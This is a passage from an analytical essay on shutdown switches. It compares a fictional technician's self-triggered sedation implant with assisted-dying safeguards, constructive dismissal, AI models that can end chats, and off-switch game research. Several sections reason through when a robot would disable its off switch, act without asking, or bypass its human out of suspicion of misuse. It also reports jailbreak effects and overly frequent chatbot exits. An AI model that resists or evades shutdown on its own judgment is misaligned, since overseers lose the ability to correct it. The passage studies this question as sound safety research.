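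Zittrain acknowledged that governments might send more weapons abroad if they believed they could disable them later. This could happen even if the switches worked perfectly, but if they turned out to be easy to bypass, the world would be worse off than before.

### Leaving as leverage

Zittrain remarked that if the supplier kept the switch, many buyers "would no doubt turn elsewhere". A supplier that wants to keep selling tanks has to care about losing buyers, and the same kind of pressure might protect a subject that can shut itself down.

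The economist Albert Hirschman analysed such pressure in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers or members whom an organisation treats badly can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the people making them could plausibly leave, and loyalty may keep them complaining for longer before they go. A trigger of her own gives Ruth a crude form of exit. She might prefer to resign, but if she can't leave the building, making herself unconscious may be the only exit she has.

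Suppose the director earns 100 from Ruth's work and could gain another 30 by mistreating her, perhaps by making her handle compounds without proper rest. He gets 130 if she puts up with it and nothing if she responds by shutting herself down for good. If she would shut herself down with probability *p*, mistreating her brings him (1 − *p*) × 130 on average. This is less than 100 whenever *p* is above about 23%, so he should leave her alone if he thinks the probability is higher than that.

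The threat is weaker if he can replace Ruth. With a replacement worth 90, he would mistreat her unless he thought the chance of her leaving was above 75%. With a replacement worth 100 or more, he would lose nothing if she left, so the threat would not deter him. The table adds a director who wants her gone because she will tell an auditor about the exposure records, and he would lose 500 if she did. All the figures are invented.

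| The director's situation | Ruth stays and he treats her properly | Ruth stays and he mistreats her | Ruth shuts herself down for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| He can't replace her | 100 | 130 | 0 |
| He has a replacement worth 90 | 100 | 130 | 90 |
| She will talk to the auditor | −400 | −370 | 0 |

In the last row, the best outcome for him is that Ruth shuts herself down. If she tells him she will do so unless he stops threatening her, she is offering him what he wants. He may even mistreat her more, hoping she will press the wristband so that he doesn't have to order the duty officer to shut her down.

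Leaving puts pressure on an organisation only if the people running it mind the loss. Hirschman observed that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their critics to go into voluntary exile, because a critic abroad was less trouble than one at home. He also described how Nigeria's state railway failed to improve when customers moved to lorries, because public money covered its losses and the customers who left were the ones who would have complained the loudest.

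Arms suppliers face a similar calculation. A supplier that disabled an ally's tanks over a minor quarrel might lose that ally's orders and frighten its other customers. But if the supplier now regards the ally as an enemy, it no longer wants those orders, and only the other customers' reaction is left to restrain it.

Even a director who needs Ruth has some room to mistreat her, because she has a reason to leave only if staying is worse for her than being unconscious. If an ordinary day is worth 10 to her and an unconscious one is worth 0, he can make her days worse by up to 9 and she will still prefer to be awake, so a threat to leave would be a bluff. The trigger therefore protects her much better against torture than against bad shifts. A customer who can go to a competitor is harder to exploit, because the customer's alternative is better than going without.

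The control room can also cut each absence short by sending the waking signal whenever she passes out. She can press the wristband again, though, and a technician who keeps passing out does no useful work, so her threat is still somewhat effective. It would be much less effective against a director who could take the wristband away while she was unconscious.

The threat to leave could deter one kind of misuse. The director might want Ruth unconscious on the morning of the audit and back at her bench in the afternoon. She could warn him that if he does this, she will never work for him again. If her work is worth 100 to him and the auditor's visit could cost him only 60, he should leave her awake. But if the visit could cost him 500, he will have her put under and look for another technician.

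## Whether a request for shutdown is the subject's own

When the auditor asks why Ruth is unconscious, the director will need an explanation. If the station allowed shutdowns only for delirium, he would have to claim that she had an attack, and the auditor could check the monitor footage or ask whoever was working beside her. Because the station also allows shutdowns on request, he can write in the log that she asked for one. Nobody expects much evidence of a request, and Ruth, who could best deny making it, is unconscious. The right to request a shutdown, which the personnel office offered as a reassurance, may therefore make the switch easier to misuse.

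He could get a false request in four ways. He could forge one by telling the duty officer that Ruth had radioed when she hadn't. He could coerce one by threatening to sack her brother unless she radios. He could induce one by cutting off her heating and giving her double shifts until she would rather be unconscious. Or he could use an outdated one, such as a form she signed during a bad week last winter and has since regretted.

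Induced requests are probably the hardest to recognise. Ruth makes the request herself, nobody threatens her, and she means it at the time. It is still misuse if the director made her miserable so that she would ask.

### Shutdowns with a false label

Suppose that stations like Ruth's record 40 requested shutdowns in a year. The subjects asked for 30 of them. Controllers ordered the other 10 for hostile reasons and labelled them as requests. A quarter of the "requested" shutdowns are then hostile, but anyone reading the logs would think the subjects had asked for all 40.

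Now suppose an inspector examines every label, rejects nine in ten of the false ones and accepts all the true ones. That leaves 31 requested shutdowns, one of which (about 3%) is hostile.

This makes the logs much more accurate, but it may not help the subjects. If the inspector reads the logs at the end of the year, all ten victims have already been shut down, and the review only corrects the records. Fear of the inspector might still deter some controllers. If the duty officer can't press the switch until the inspector has accepted the request, nine of the ten are not shut down. Even then, a rejection has to block the shutdown under any label, or the director can order it again and give delirium as the reason.

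He could also keep submitting requests. If each false request has an independent one in ten chance of getting past the inspector, he is more likely than not to succeed by the seventh attempt. An inspector who remembers the earlier requests should become suspicious well before then.

The check can also harm people whose requests are true. If the inspector rejects one in ten true requests, three people who wanted to go under have to stay awake, perhaps in pain. The hostile share of accepted requests hardly changes, at one in 28, so a station that watched only that figure would not notice these three people.

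### How assisted-dying laws test a request

Assisted-dying laws need ways to distinguish real requests from false ones, because mistakes cannot be undone. In Oregon, a capable adult with a terminal disease that doctors expect to cause death within six months may ask for a prescription to end his or her life. Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon's Death with Dignity Act* gives the text of the law. The patient must ask aloud, ask in writing, and ask aloud again at least 15 days after the first oral request. Two witnesses must attest that, as far as they know, the patient is capable, acting voluntarily and not being coerced. A second doctor must examine the patient, confirm the diagnosis, and verify that the patient is capable, informed and acting voluntarily. If either doctor suspects that depression or another disorder is impairing the patient's judgement, a psychiatrist or psychologist must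 rule this out before the patient can receive the prescription.

The wait and the second oral request guard mainly against outdated requests. When the patient asks again, the doctor must offer a chance to withdraw the request. Since 2019, patients have been able to skip the rest of a waiting period if doctors expect them to die before it ends. This exception reduces protection in cases where waiting would defeat the purpose.

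Patients must be of sound mind to make the request, but they can withdraw it at any time and in any way, whatever their mental state. If a confused patient says no, the request lapses, because wrongly dropping a request is better than wrongly carrying out one that can't be undone. The same rule would suit Ruth if she asked to go under to escape pain. It would suit her colleagues less if she asked because she felt an attack coming and the delirium then made her withdraw the request.

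Oregon relies on witnesses and the criminal law to protect against forgery and coercion. Forging a request or hiding a withdrawal in order to cause a patient's death is a serious felony, and so is pressuring a patient into making a request. At least one witness must not be a relative, stand to inherit anything, or own, run or work at the facility treating the patient, but the other witness may be an heir.

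New York's law, which took effect in August 2026, is stricter in several ways. According to NYSED (2026), the state department that licenses doctors, nobody who may benefit financially from the death can witness the patient's oral request or interpret for the patient, and every patient must have a mental health evaluation. The New York State Senate's text of the amending law requires an audio or video recording of the oral request, which stays in the patient's medical record permanently. A recording is much harder to forge than a note in a file. Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2899-E* also bars requests made by a patient's health care agent or in an advance directive, which rules out the equivalent of the form that Ruth signed last winter.

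Stricter tests also burden people whose requests are real. Compassion & Choices' *A psychiatrist's case for meaningful last words* reports that Barry Perlman, a retired psychiatrist who has long supported aid-in-dying laws, at first thought it was an arduous imposition to make dying patients record a statement at such a vulnerable time.

Oregon's patients have a further protection that Ruth lacks. The law does not authorise a doctor or anyone else to end a patient's life, so the patient must take the final step. Someone who forged a request could obtain a prescription, but the patient could decline to use it. At the station, a forged request leads the duty officer to press the switch.

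### The disability-rights objection

These laws protect least against induced requests. Oregon voids any contract term that would affect whether someone makes or withdraws a request, and it bars insurers from making a policy depend on one, which removes some financial pressure. The doctor must also tell the patient about alternatives such as hospice care and pain control, but doesn't have to make sure the patient can get them.

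Disability-rights groups such as Not Dead Yet think this gap is serious. A patient might ask to die because she can't get help at home, or because her family treats her as a burden, and still convince two doctors that she is capable and acting voluntarily. They also fear that doctors will accept a disabled patient's wish to die as reasonable but treat the same wish in someone else as a sign that the person needs help.

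Supporters of the laws reply that a patient must have a terminal disease, and that neither state lets anyone qualify solely because of age or disability. They add that refusing a capable patient leaves her with the same illness, no better care and one fewer choice.

The rule about disability does more to address the fear that the law singles out disabled people than the fear about poor care. Someone can be both disabled and terminally ill, and might never have asked if she had had a good carer. Supporters could accept this and still think the state should provide the carer without taking away the choice. Neither side's argument settles the matter for the other, but the objection does show that a test that examines only the person asking can miss her circumstances, since Ruth could easily pass one while her heating was off.

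### Resigning because of what the employer did

Employment law deals with a similar problem by examining the employer's conduct. An employer who wants to get rid of someone without dismissing her can make the job so unpleasant that she resigns. In Great Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 treats her resignation as a dismissal if the employer's conduct entitled her to leave without notice. Lawyers call this constructive dismissal.

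A resignation counts as constructive dismissal only if the employer has done something fairly bad. In *Western Excavating v Sharp* (1978), an employer suspended a man without pay. He was short of money and asked for the holiday pay he had built up, and when the employer refused, he resigned to get it. The Court of Appeal held that this was not constructive dismissal, which required a serious breach of contract, because the employer had not broken the contract at all. American courts use a different test. In *Pennsylvania State Police v. Suders* (2004), the US Supreme Court asked whether conditions had become so intolerable that a reasonable person would have felt compelled to resign.

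Either test would catch some induced requests that Oregon's would miss. If the director cut off Ruth's heating, an inspector using the employment approach would ask about the heating as well as Ruth's state of mind. But both tests could miss a request Ruth made because the director had made her days considerably worse without breaking her contract or making them intolerable.

A tribunal that finds constructive dismissal decides that what looked like a resignation was a dismissal. This helps the employee because she is still around to bring the claim and receive compensation. Ruth may not be, if the only people who can wake her are the ones she would be complaining about. Someone would therefore need to examine the director's conduct before the duty officer pressed the switch.

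That takes time, and some requests can't wait. If Ruth feels an attack coming, she can't spend 15 days confirming that she means it. But if the station checked slow requests carefully and granted urgent ones at once, the director would have a reason to make every false request urgent. The station could reduce this problem by having an outsider wake Ruth soon after each urgent shutdown and ask whether she had wanted it. Oregon can't check afterward in this way, because its mistakes are permanent.

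### Models that can end a conversation

Some AI models can already leave a conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had given two of its models this ability in its consumer chat products (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*). Claude is to use it only when a user explicitly asks it to end the chat, or as a last resort when a user has persisted with abuse or harmful requests despite several attempts to redirect the conversation. Anthropic directs Claude not to leave if users may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

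The feature ends one conversation but leaves the model running. The user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from it, so a mistaken exit does little damage.

Anthropic said it wanted low-cost ways to reduce risks to its models' welfare, in case they had any. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks and had shown a pattern of apparent distress with users who sought harmful content. It also tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it could. The company thought the feature might also help with alignment and safeguards.

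How often Claude uses the ability is less clear. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a reporter's attempt to make Claude end a conversation, in which the model "just kept chatting and refused to hang up."

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the ban covers extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. It exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes, and model testing and research. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reported that the rules take effect on 12 November. Claude's ability to end interactions remains "the primary enforcement mechanism", according to the policy as quoted in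 Geo News' *Anthropic's new policy allows Claude to end abusive conversations* (2026).

Anthropic introduced the exits mainly so that a model could leave a chat it might find distressing. Under the new policy, Claude also uses them to enforce a company rule against users. So when Claude ends a chat in December, an outsider won't easily be able to tell whether it wanted to leave, was enforcing the rule, or both.

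A model's exit from a conversation can be largely the company's decision, as it was with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could end conversations in 2023. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) quotes versions of the chatbot's instructions published by users, one of which told it to stop responding whenever it was in a confrontation with a user. An automated filter could also end a chat. Users complained that the chatbot left too often, and Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft mainly wanted to avoid controversial output. Someone who read only the transcripts might have thought the chatbot left because it had lost patience.

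Instructions can also keep a model in a conversation. Anthropic tells Claude to stay if a user may be in danger. The rule is sensible, but it means an outsider can't treat Claude's staying as evidence that it is content to stay.

### How often models leave when they can

Ensign and colleagues studied when models would choose to leave a conversation if given the option. They offered it in three ways: a tool the model could call, a phrase it could write, and a message that paused the conversation and asked whether it wanted to go on. They then took the user messages from people's real conversations with other chatbots and had three smaller models answer them in order. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

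The true rates are probably lower. Models seemed to leave more often when continuing another model's conversation than their own, which may have inflated the figures up to fourfold. Some exits were also plainly false. After correcting for both problems, the researchers estimated that models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations.

The false exits resemble the invented labelling example. When asked in the pausing message whether to continue or exit, Qwen 2.5 7B appeared to choose exit in 8,319 cases. In 1,852 of them (22%), it had misunderstood the question. For instance, if the user had been asking for translations, the model might treat the question about leaving as another text to translate. These errors came from confusion rather than hostility, but a log that recorded every exit as a preference would still have been wrong in those 1,852 cases.

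The researchers first tried asking again, as Oregon does. Asking the model to confirm its exit caught only three of the 1,852 false exits, and letting it reason before confirming caught 166. Asking twice is useful when a person's mood or circumstances may change between the requests, but here the model was still making the same mistake a moment later. A separate program did better by checking the circumstances, such as whether the user had just requested a translation. The researchers considered it good enough for their tests, though not for a commercial product.

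Ensign and colleagues also wrote 1,630 short prompts to compare a much wider range of models. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for models with publicly available weights. Nearly 90% of the prompts were harmful requests, so these figures don't show how often models would leave ordinary chats. The prompts a model left also depended heavily on which of the three exits it had, and some models tended to pick whichever answer the researchers listed first or last. The researchers reply that people's preferences also change with the wording of a question, and they don't think the inconsistency makes the models' preferences unimportant. That seems fair, but the inconsistency is a good reason not to shut a model down because of one answer.

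A different result suggests that exits can reveal something that a model's ordinary answers don't show. Users sometimes write "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into doing what it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks made two of the models refuse less but tended to make them leave more. With some jailbreaks, a model would comply and yet choose to leave in up to an estimated 34% of cases. So someone who has talked a model out of refusing may not have changed everything that made it refuse. The same could be true of someone who has pressured Ruth into saying that she is happy to go under.

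However, none of these exits was a real request. The researchers truthfully told the models that their answers would not affect the conversation. Ruth might answer a survey about going under quite differently from how she would answer a duty officer who was ready to use the transmitter.

### When the controller trains the subject

A company that trains a model, writes its instructions and keeps its logs could produce all four kinds of false request, often more easily than the director could.

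The company could forge a request by editing the log. Sending each request to an outsider as the model makes it would help, much as New York's recordings do. But the company might not need to forge anything. Suppose a model has an independent 2.2% chance of asking to leave each time the company runs a certain conversation. If the company runs it a hundred times, the chance of getting at least one request is about 89%. The company could then show the outsider a real request and leave out the runs in which the model didn't ask to leave, so the outsider would need to see every run.

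Many runs would also help catch outdated requests, or requests that one copy made and others would not. Qwen once said that it did not want to talk to other users after an exit, but Ensign and colleagues found that it did not consistently repeat this, even in the same context. If Ruth said something once and denied it every other time, a careful duty officer would not press the switch.

An outsider could guard against coercion, or instructions like Bing's, by putting the question to the model without the company's instructions and in several wordings. A request that appears under only one wording probably reflects that wording more than the model.

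Training is the most difficult case, because a company can use it to change what a model asks for without threatening it or making its conditions worse. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Claude Opus 4.7 was answering questions about its welfare as if someone had trained it how to answer them. He stressed that he did not know what had happened and that Anthropic was investigating. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has a broader complaint. CBS News quotes him as writing that Anthropic is "training Claude that it may be conscious", which he thinks will make AI harder to control. If either of them is right, what a model says about its welfare may partly reflect its training.

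But everything a model asks for comes partly from training, so we can't require that a model's own requests be free of training's influence. Ruth's preferences came partly from her parents and teachers, and we don't usually say that this makes them someone else's. It seems more useful to ask whether the controller trained the model to make this particular request, and whether the controller did so after acquiring a motive. Ensign and colleagues note that developers do not deliberately train models to leave conversations, so the exits in their study are better evidence of a preference than Bing's were. They also warn that training a model to be helpful might suppress signs of distress, in which case the absence of a request would be poor evidence that the model wants to continue.

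Suppose a model reports fraud at the company that runs it, the company retrains it the following week, and it then begins asking for shutdown. If the company kept the weights from before the retraining, an outsider could put the same questions to both versions. If only the retrained version asks for shutdown, the outsider has good reason to refuse.

The outsider could also follow employment law and look at how people have been treating the model. This should be easier than with Ruth, because the outsider can rerun the conversation with a polite user in place of the abusive one. If the model no longer asks to stop, the better response is to remove the abusive user and leave the model running.

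## When a suspicious subject would leave the switch working

Suppose Ruth discovers that a strip of foil over the implant blocks the duty officer's signal. If she expects the director to misuse the switch, she has a reason to wear the foil. But the delirium is real, and the signal may one day stop her from hurting someone. Whether she should wear the foil depends on how likely she thinks it is that the director will misuse the switch, how likely she thinks it is that the signal will prevent harm, and how much is at stake in each case.

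*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot with a similar choice: it can disable its off switch, leave the switch working, or switch itself off. Since the robot can trigger the switch itself from the start, we can use the model to calculate what that ability is worth.

### The off-switch game

The robot works for a human and is considering some action. Its only aim is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know how good or bad for her the action would be. It has three options:

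- It can act without asking, for instance by disabling the switch first. The result is worth *U* to the human, and *U* may be positive or negative.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. If she lets it go ahead, the result is worth *U*. If she presses the off switch, the result is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is also worth 0.

The human knows *U*, while the robot has only probabilities. Let π(*U*) be the probability that she lets an action worth *U* go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is then

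Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The part before the minus sign is the value of waiting. The part after it is the value of acting or of switching off, whichever is higher. If Δ is positive, the robot does best by leaving the switch working and letting the human decide.

A rational human lets the action go ahead if *U* is zero or more and presses the switch if it is negative. Waiting therefore keeps every good result of acting and replaces every bad one with 0, so it can't be worse than acting. It also can't be worse than switching off, because none of its results is below 0. If the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, waiting is strictly better than either acting or switching off.

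For example, suppose the action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 7.

The argument works only if a press gives the robot information about the action. If the switch went off at random, waiting would be worth some average of acting and being off. That average can't be higher than the better of the two, so the robot would have no reason to wait.

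### How much misuse the robot would put up with

The game as it stands has no misuse, because the robot serves only one human and she presses the switch only when the action would be bad for her. To model someone like the director, we have to separate the person at the switch from the people the robot serves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention adding a second human as a question for future work.

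A simple way to model misuse is to let the robot serve everyone at the station while the director holds the switch. Suppose he always stops a bad action, but also stops a good one with probability *m*. In the example, acting is still worth 1, but waiting is now worth 7(1 − *m*). Waiting is better when *m* is below 6/7, or about 86%, so the robot would leave the switch working even if it expected the director to stop four out of five good actions.

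The robot is this tolerant because it has serious doubts about the action. If it is more confident, it puts up with much less:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if *m* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7(1 − *m*) | 86% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5(1 − *m*) | 10.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9(1 − *m*) | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10(1 − *m*) | 0% |

The limit is the harm the robot expects from a bad action, divided by the benefit it expects from a good one. In the second row, this is (5% × 20) ÷ (95% × 10), or about 10.5%. If the bad result were −200 instead of −20, the limit would be above 100%, and the robot would wait however often the director misused the switch. When the robot is confident, even a small loss from asking can lower the limit a lot. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) extends the game to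 include such losses. If the loss is 0.5, the limit in the second row falls to about 5.3%.

A robot that is certain the action is good won't tolerate any misuse. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes a related argument about agents that treat their goal as settled. (Clark's "veto" is the human's power to override the machine, so it runs in the opposite direction from Ruth's.) If such an agent also thinks that an override could never correct one of its mistakes, the veto is only an expected loss to it. Clark accepts that an agent with real doubts about its objective may prefer to keep the veto.

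A suspicious subject can respond without disabling the switch. Clark also lists putting up with the risk, becoming indispensable, and influencing the people who hold the override. Ruth could leave the implant uncovered and make herself harder to replace, and the switch would still work in an attack.

Designers could make a robot tolerate more misuse by making it less sure of itself. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants does less good for the human, and the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose between.

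A robot that waits because *m* is low enough has judged the risk worth taking, but it isn't protected. Clark cites the philosopher Philip Pettit, who distinguishes people who escape interference because the powerful happen to like them from people who are more or less invulnerable to it. Ruth belonged to the first group until she found out about the exposure records. Her estimate of *m* may have been accurate then, but *m* rose the day the director learned what she knew.

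The estimate could also vary from day to day. If Ruth expects misuse only when an auditor visits, she would do better to wear the foil on the morning of the visit and leave the implant uncovered the rest of the year. Her colleagues would then have no protection from her if she had an attack that morning.

### What the robot's own trigger is worth

So far, the person at the switch has stopped every bad action, and the robot has never had a reason to switch itself off. Suppose instead that the action has a 30% chance of being worth +10 and a 70% chance of being worth −20, and that the person stops 20% of good actions and fails to stop 30% of bad ones.

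Acting is worth 3 − 14 = −11. Waiting is worth (80% × 3) − (30% × 14) = 2.4 − 4.2 = −1.8. Switching off is worth 0, so the robot should press its own trigger. Without the trigger, its best option would be to wait, which is worth −1.8, so the trigger is worth 1.8 to it.

It may look as though the trigger has protected the robot against both of the other person's failings. Changing one failing at a time gives a different picture:

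| Good actions stopped | Bad actions missed | Value of waiting | Value of the own trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3 | 0 |
| 20% | 0% | 2.4 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 30% | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 30% | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 30% | −4.2 | 4.2 |

If the person at the switch never misses a bad action, the trigger is worth nothing to the robot, even if that person also stops every good action. When the person misuses the switch, the robot is off and the result is 0, the same as if the robot had pressed it first. When the person misses a needed shutdown, the result is −20, and the robot could have gotten 0 by pressing the switch itself. The trigger can therefore protect the robot against missed shutdowns but not against misuse.

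But the bottom half of the table shows that if some bad actions get through, more misuse makes the trigger more valuable, because fewer good results are left to make up for the bad ones. A suspicious robot may therefore have a good reason to want a trigger. It lets the robot switch itself off when the person at the switch has become so unreliable that waiting does more harm than good. With misuse at 20%, this happens once that person misses more than about 17% of bad actions. Pressing the trigger still doesn't bring back any of the good actions that the misuse stopped.

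The result also depends on treating every shutdown as equally bad. Suppose the director tampers with the robot whenever he switches it off for his own reasons, making those shutdowns worth −5 instead of 0. If he stops every bad action but also 80% of good ones, waiting is worth 30% × (20% × 10 − 80% × 5) = −0.6, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Its trigger would then protect it from the tampering, much as Ruth's wristband could spare her from torture, provided the director couldn't tamper with the robot once it was off. The robot still couldn't carry out the good action.

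### The person at the switch

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalizes this arithmetic. It shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. The human's accuracy can differ between the two cases, so she can be reliable about bad actions and unreliable about good ones, which is what misuse requires.

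Their formulas imply that waiting can be the best option only if the person at the switch stops bad actions more often than good ones. Even then, waiting may not be best. The robot in the last example would rather switch itself off, although the person there stops 70% of bad actions and 20% of good ones.

Wängberg and colleagues fit human error into game theory by treating someone who errs as a rational player who sometimes wants the exact opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this artificial, since people don't usually try to minimise their own utility. They assume instead that the human compares the options with some random error, so she is most likely to choose wrongly when the options are close in value. They conclude that a robot facing such a human will leave its switch working only if it is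 uncertain about what she wants.

Benavoli and colleagues are probably right about honest mistakes, but Wängberg's odd human describes a misuser fairly well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. In one version of their formula, she would stop an action worth +1 about 45% of the time, an action worth +10 about 12% of the time, and an action worth +100 almost never. The director does the reverse, because the more good Ruth's conversation with the auditor would do for everyone else, the more he wants to prevent it. Ruth could therefore predict very little about the director from the duty officer's record of honest mistakes.

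The robot may also learn almost nothing from a press if it can't tell whether an honest human or the director ordered it. An honest human's press is evidence that the robot's action was bad, while the director's may be evidence that the action was good, and the robot has to average the two.

### When a small chance of error is enough

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how little unreliability can stop a confident robot from waiting. In its example, Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks and Alice always answers correctly, she says yes 90% of the time, and the booking is then worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 90% × 45 = 40.5, only half a point more than booking at once.

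Alice's answer may sometimes be misleading, because she is lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically, or because Rob mishears her. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, Rob does better by booking without asking.

Neth's error rate covers wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals, but nearly all the damage comes from the refusals. A wrong refusal loses Alice a hotel worth 45 on average, while a wrong approval leaves her only 5 worse off, and Rob thinks there is a 10% chance that she would dislike the hotel. Even if her refusals were the only answers that could be misleading, the limit would still be about 1.2%. So Neth's figure is almost exactly a limit on *m*.

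One objection is that an error rate above 1% is too pessimistic. Neth replies that we can construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident. Another objection is that Rob should sometimes overrule Alice if her answers are unreliable. Neth accepts this when Rob's beliefs are reasonable. But the game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from getting every detail of the robot's goals right. If the robot will wait only when it starts with sensible beliefs, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, including how much it suspects its controller.

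Neth doubts that it would be feasible to avoid the problem by building a robot that never suspects anyone, and points out that such a robot would have a poor model of human psychology. It would do badly at tasks such as playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and often betray each other. It would also keep deferring to the director after everyone else at the station had stopped trusting him.

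Neth also distinguishes deferring to someone from learning from them. If 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. An agent may always be willing to listen and still refuse to hand over the decision, and a robot that listens to a shutdown order before deciding whether to obey it has a veto.

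Some agents might not want even free information. A well-known theorem holds that such information never makes a decision worse on average, but it assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, since the answer might mislead it. Correct updating also takes so much computation that real systems will probably only approximate it.

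Neth's title is accurate, but "not guaranteed" is a much weaker claim than "unlikely". In the hotel example, Alice loses at most half a point on average if Rob doesn't ask, as long as Rob's beliefs are right. Neth's best reply is that one such mistake by a powerful system might be enough to do lasting harm. He borrows an example in which a robot carries out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. If the robot was fairly sure people would approve and slightly unsure their answer would be reliable, it might not have asked them first.

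### If the robot's beliefs are wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a robot whose programmers may have made a mistake. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a human wants by observing her. Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the robot counts the −50 as +54.

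A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers her average result across all cases by 2.5. She gains at most 2 in each of the other cases, so her expected result is negative however well she gives instructions. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the robot is certain that going ahead is better.

Carey then makes the robot obey shutdown orders automatically, whatever it calculates. The human can now ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one. She gets 1 in the 90% of cases in which the robot works properly and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a way to avoid the switch, it does so, and the expected result is negative again.

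Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, simple module that people can check thoroughly and that overrides the rest of the system, even if the rest is full of errors. The robot should also have no incentive to remove the module. With such a module, the robot needs to be right about little for the switch to work, unlike in the original game.

The module would also stop a robot from disabling its switch on an unfounded suspicion, but it would do the same if the suspicion were correct. The robot that is 95% sure its action is good gives up 9.5 − 8.5 = 1 on average if it wrongly suspects misuse and acts without asking. If the director does stop half of all good actions and the module forces the robot to wait, the loss is 8.5 − 4.75 = 3.75. On these figures, the module does more harm than good unless unfounded suspicion is at least about four times as common as correct suspicion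 of a director this bad. If the bad result were −2,000, however, each unfounded decision not to wait would lose 100 on average, and the module would look much better. The case for it is therefore stronger for a powerful AI system than for one technician.

In a proposal by Milli and colleagues (2017), which Carey discusses, the robot follows orders for a trial period and then tests whether its model of the human predicts those orders. If the model predicts them badly, the robot concludes that it has misunderstood her and obeys from then on. Carey objects that a robot with a faulty picture of the world might pass this test. For example, a robot that can't distinguish two actions may think it is predicting the human perfectly while it does the wrong one. The test could also make misuse worse, because a director whose orders made no sense for the station would be hard to predict, and the robot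 would respond by obeying him permanently.

Other researchers no longer rely on the robot's uncertainty to make it defer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes the off-switch game as a special case, and its robot defers because of rewards it has learned. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities guarantees corrigibility in a one-step version of the game. These approaches might keep a switch working when uncertainty would not. But a robot that has learned to defer under honest overseers may well keep deferring when a dishonest one takes over.

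### If each side knows something the other doesn't

A robot may have reason to bypass the switch even if nobody makes a mistake or means any harm. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a human wants an AI system to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether the code it has is written for the old version or the new one, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely:

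| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human stops the code on the old version, where it is worth −1 on average, and lets it run on the new version, where it is worth 2 on average. Stopped code is worth 0, so the overall average is 1. They do better if the AI runs old-version code at once and waits only with new-version code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The best plan has the AI bypass the human half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and the AI wants exactly what she wants.

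Garber and colleagues prove that one side can safely make every decision if it knows everything the other side knows, or if the other side can share everything it has observed. But giving the human only some of the missing information, or allowing only limited communication, can make the AI defer to her less often.

At the station, Ruth knows about the exposure records and the duty officer doesn't. If she shows them to the duty officer, an order to put her under on the morning of the audit will look very different, and the duty officer may refuse to carry it out. Telling the director would not help, because he already knows. Garber and colleagues assume that both sides want the same result, so the only possible problem is that someone lacks information. Benavoli and colleagues make a similar assumption when they show that the human has no reason to lie to the robot, since the robot is trying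 to give her what she wants. Where the subject and the controller want different things, the controller may have good reason to lie, and more information may not make him less likely to press the switch.

### If the subject wants to keep running

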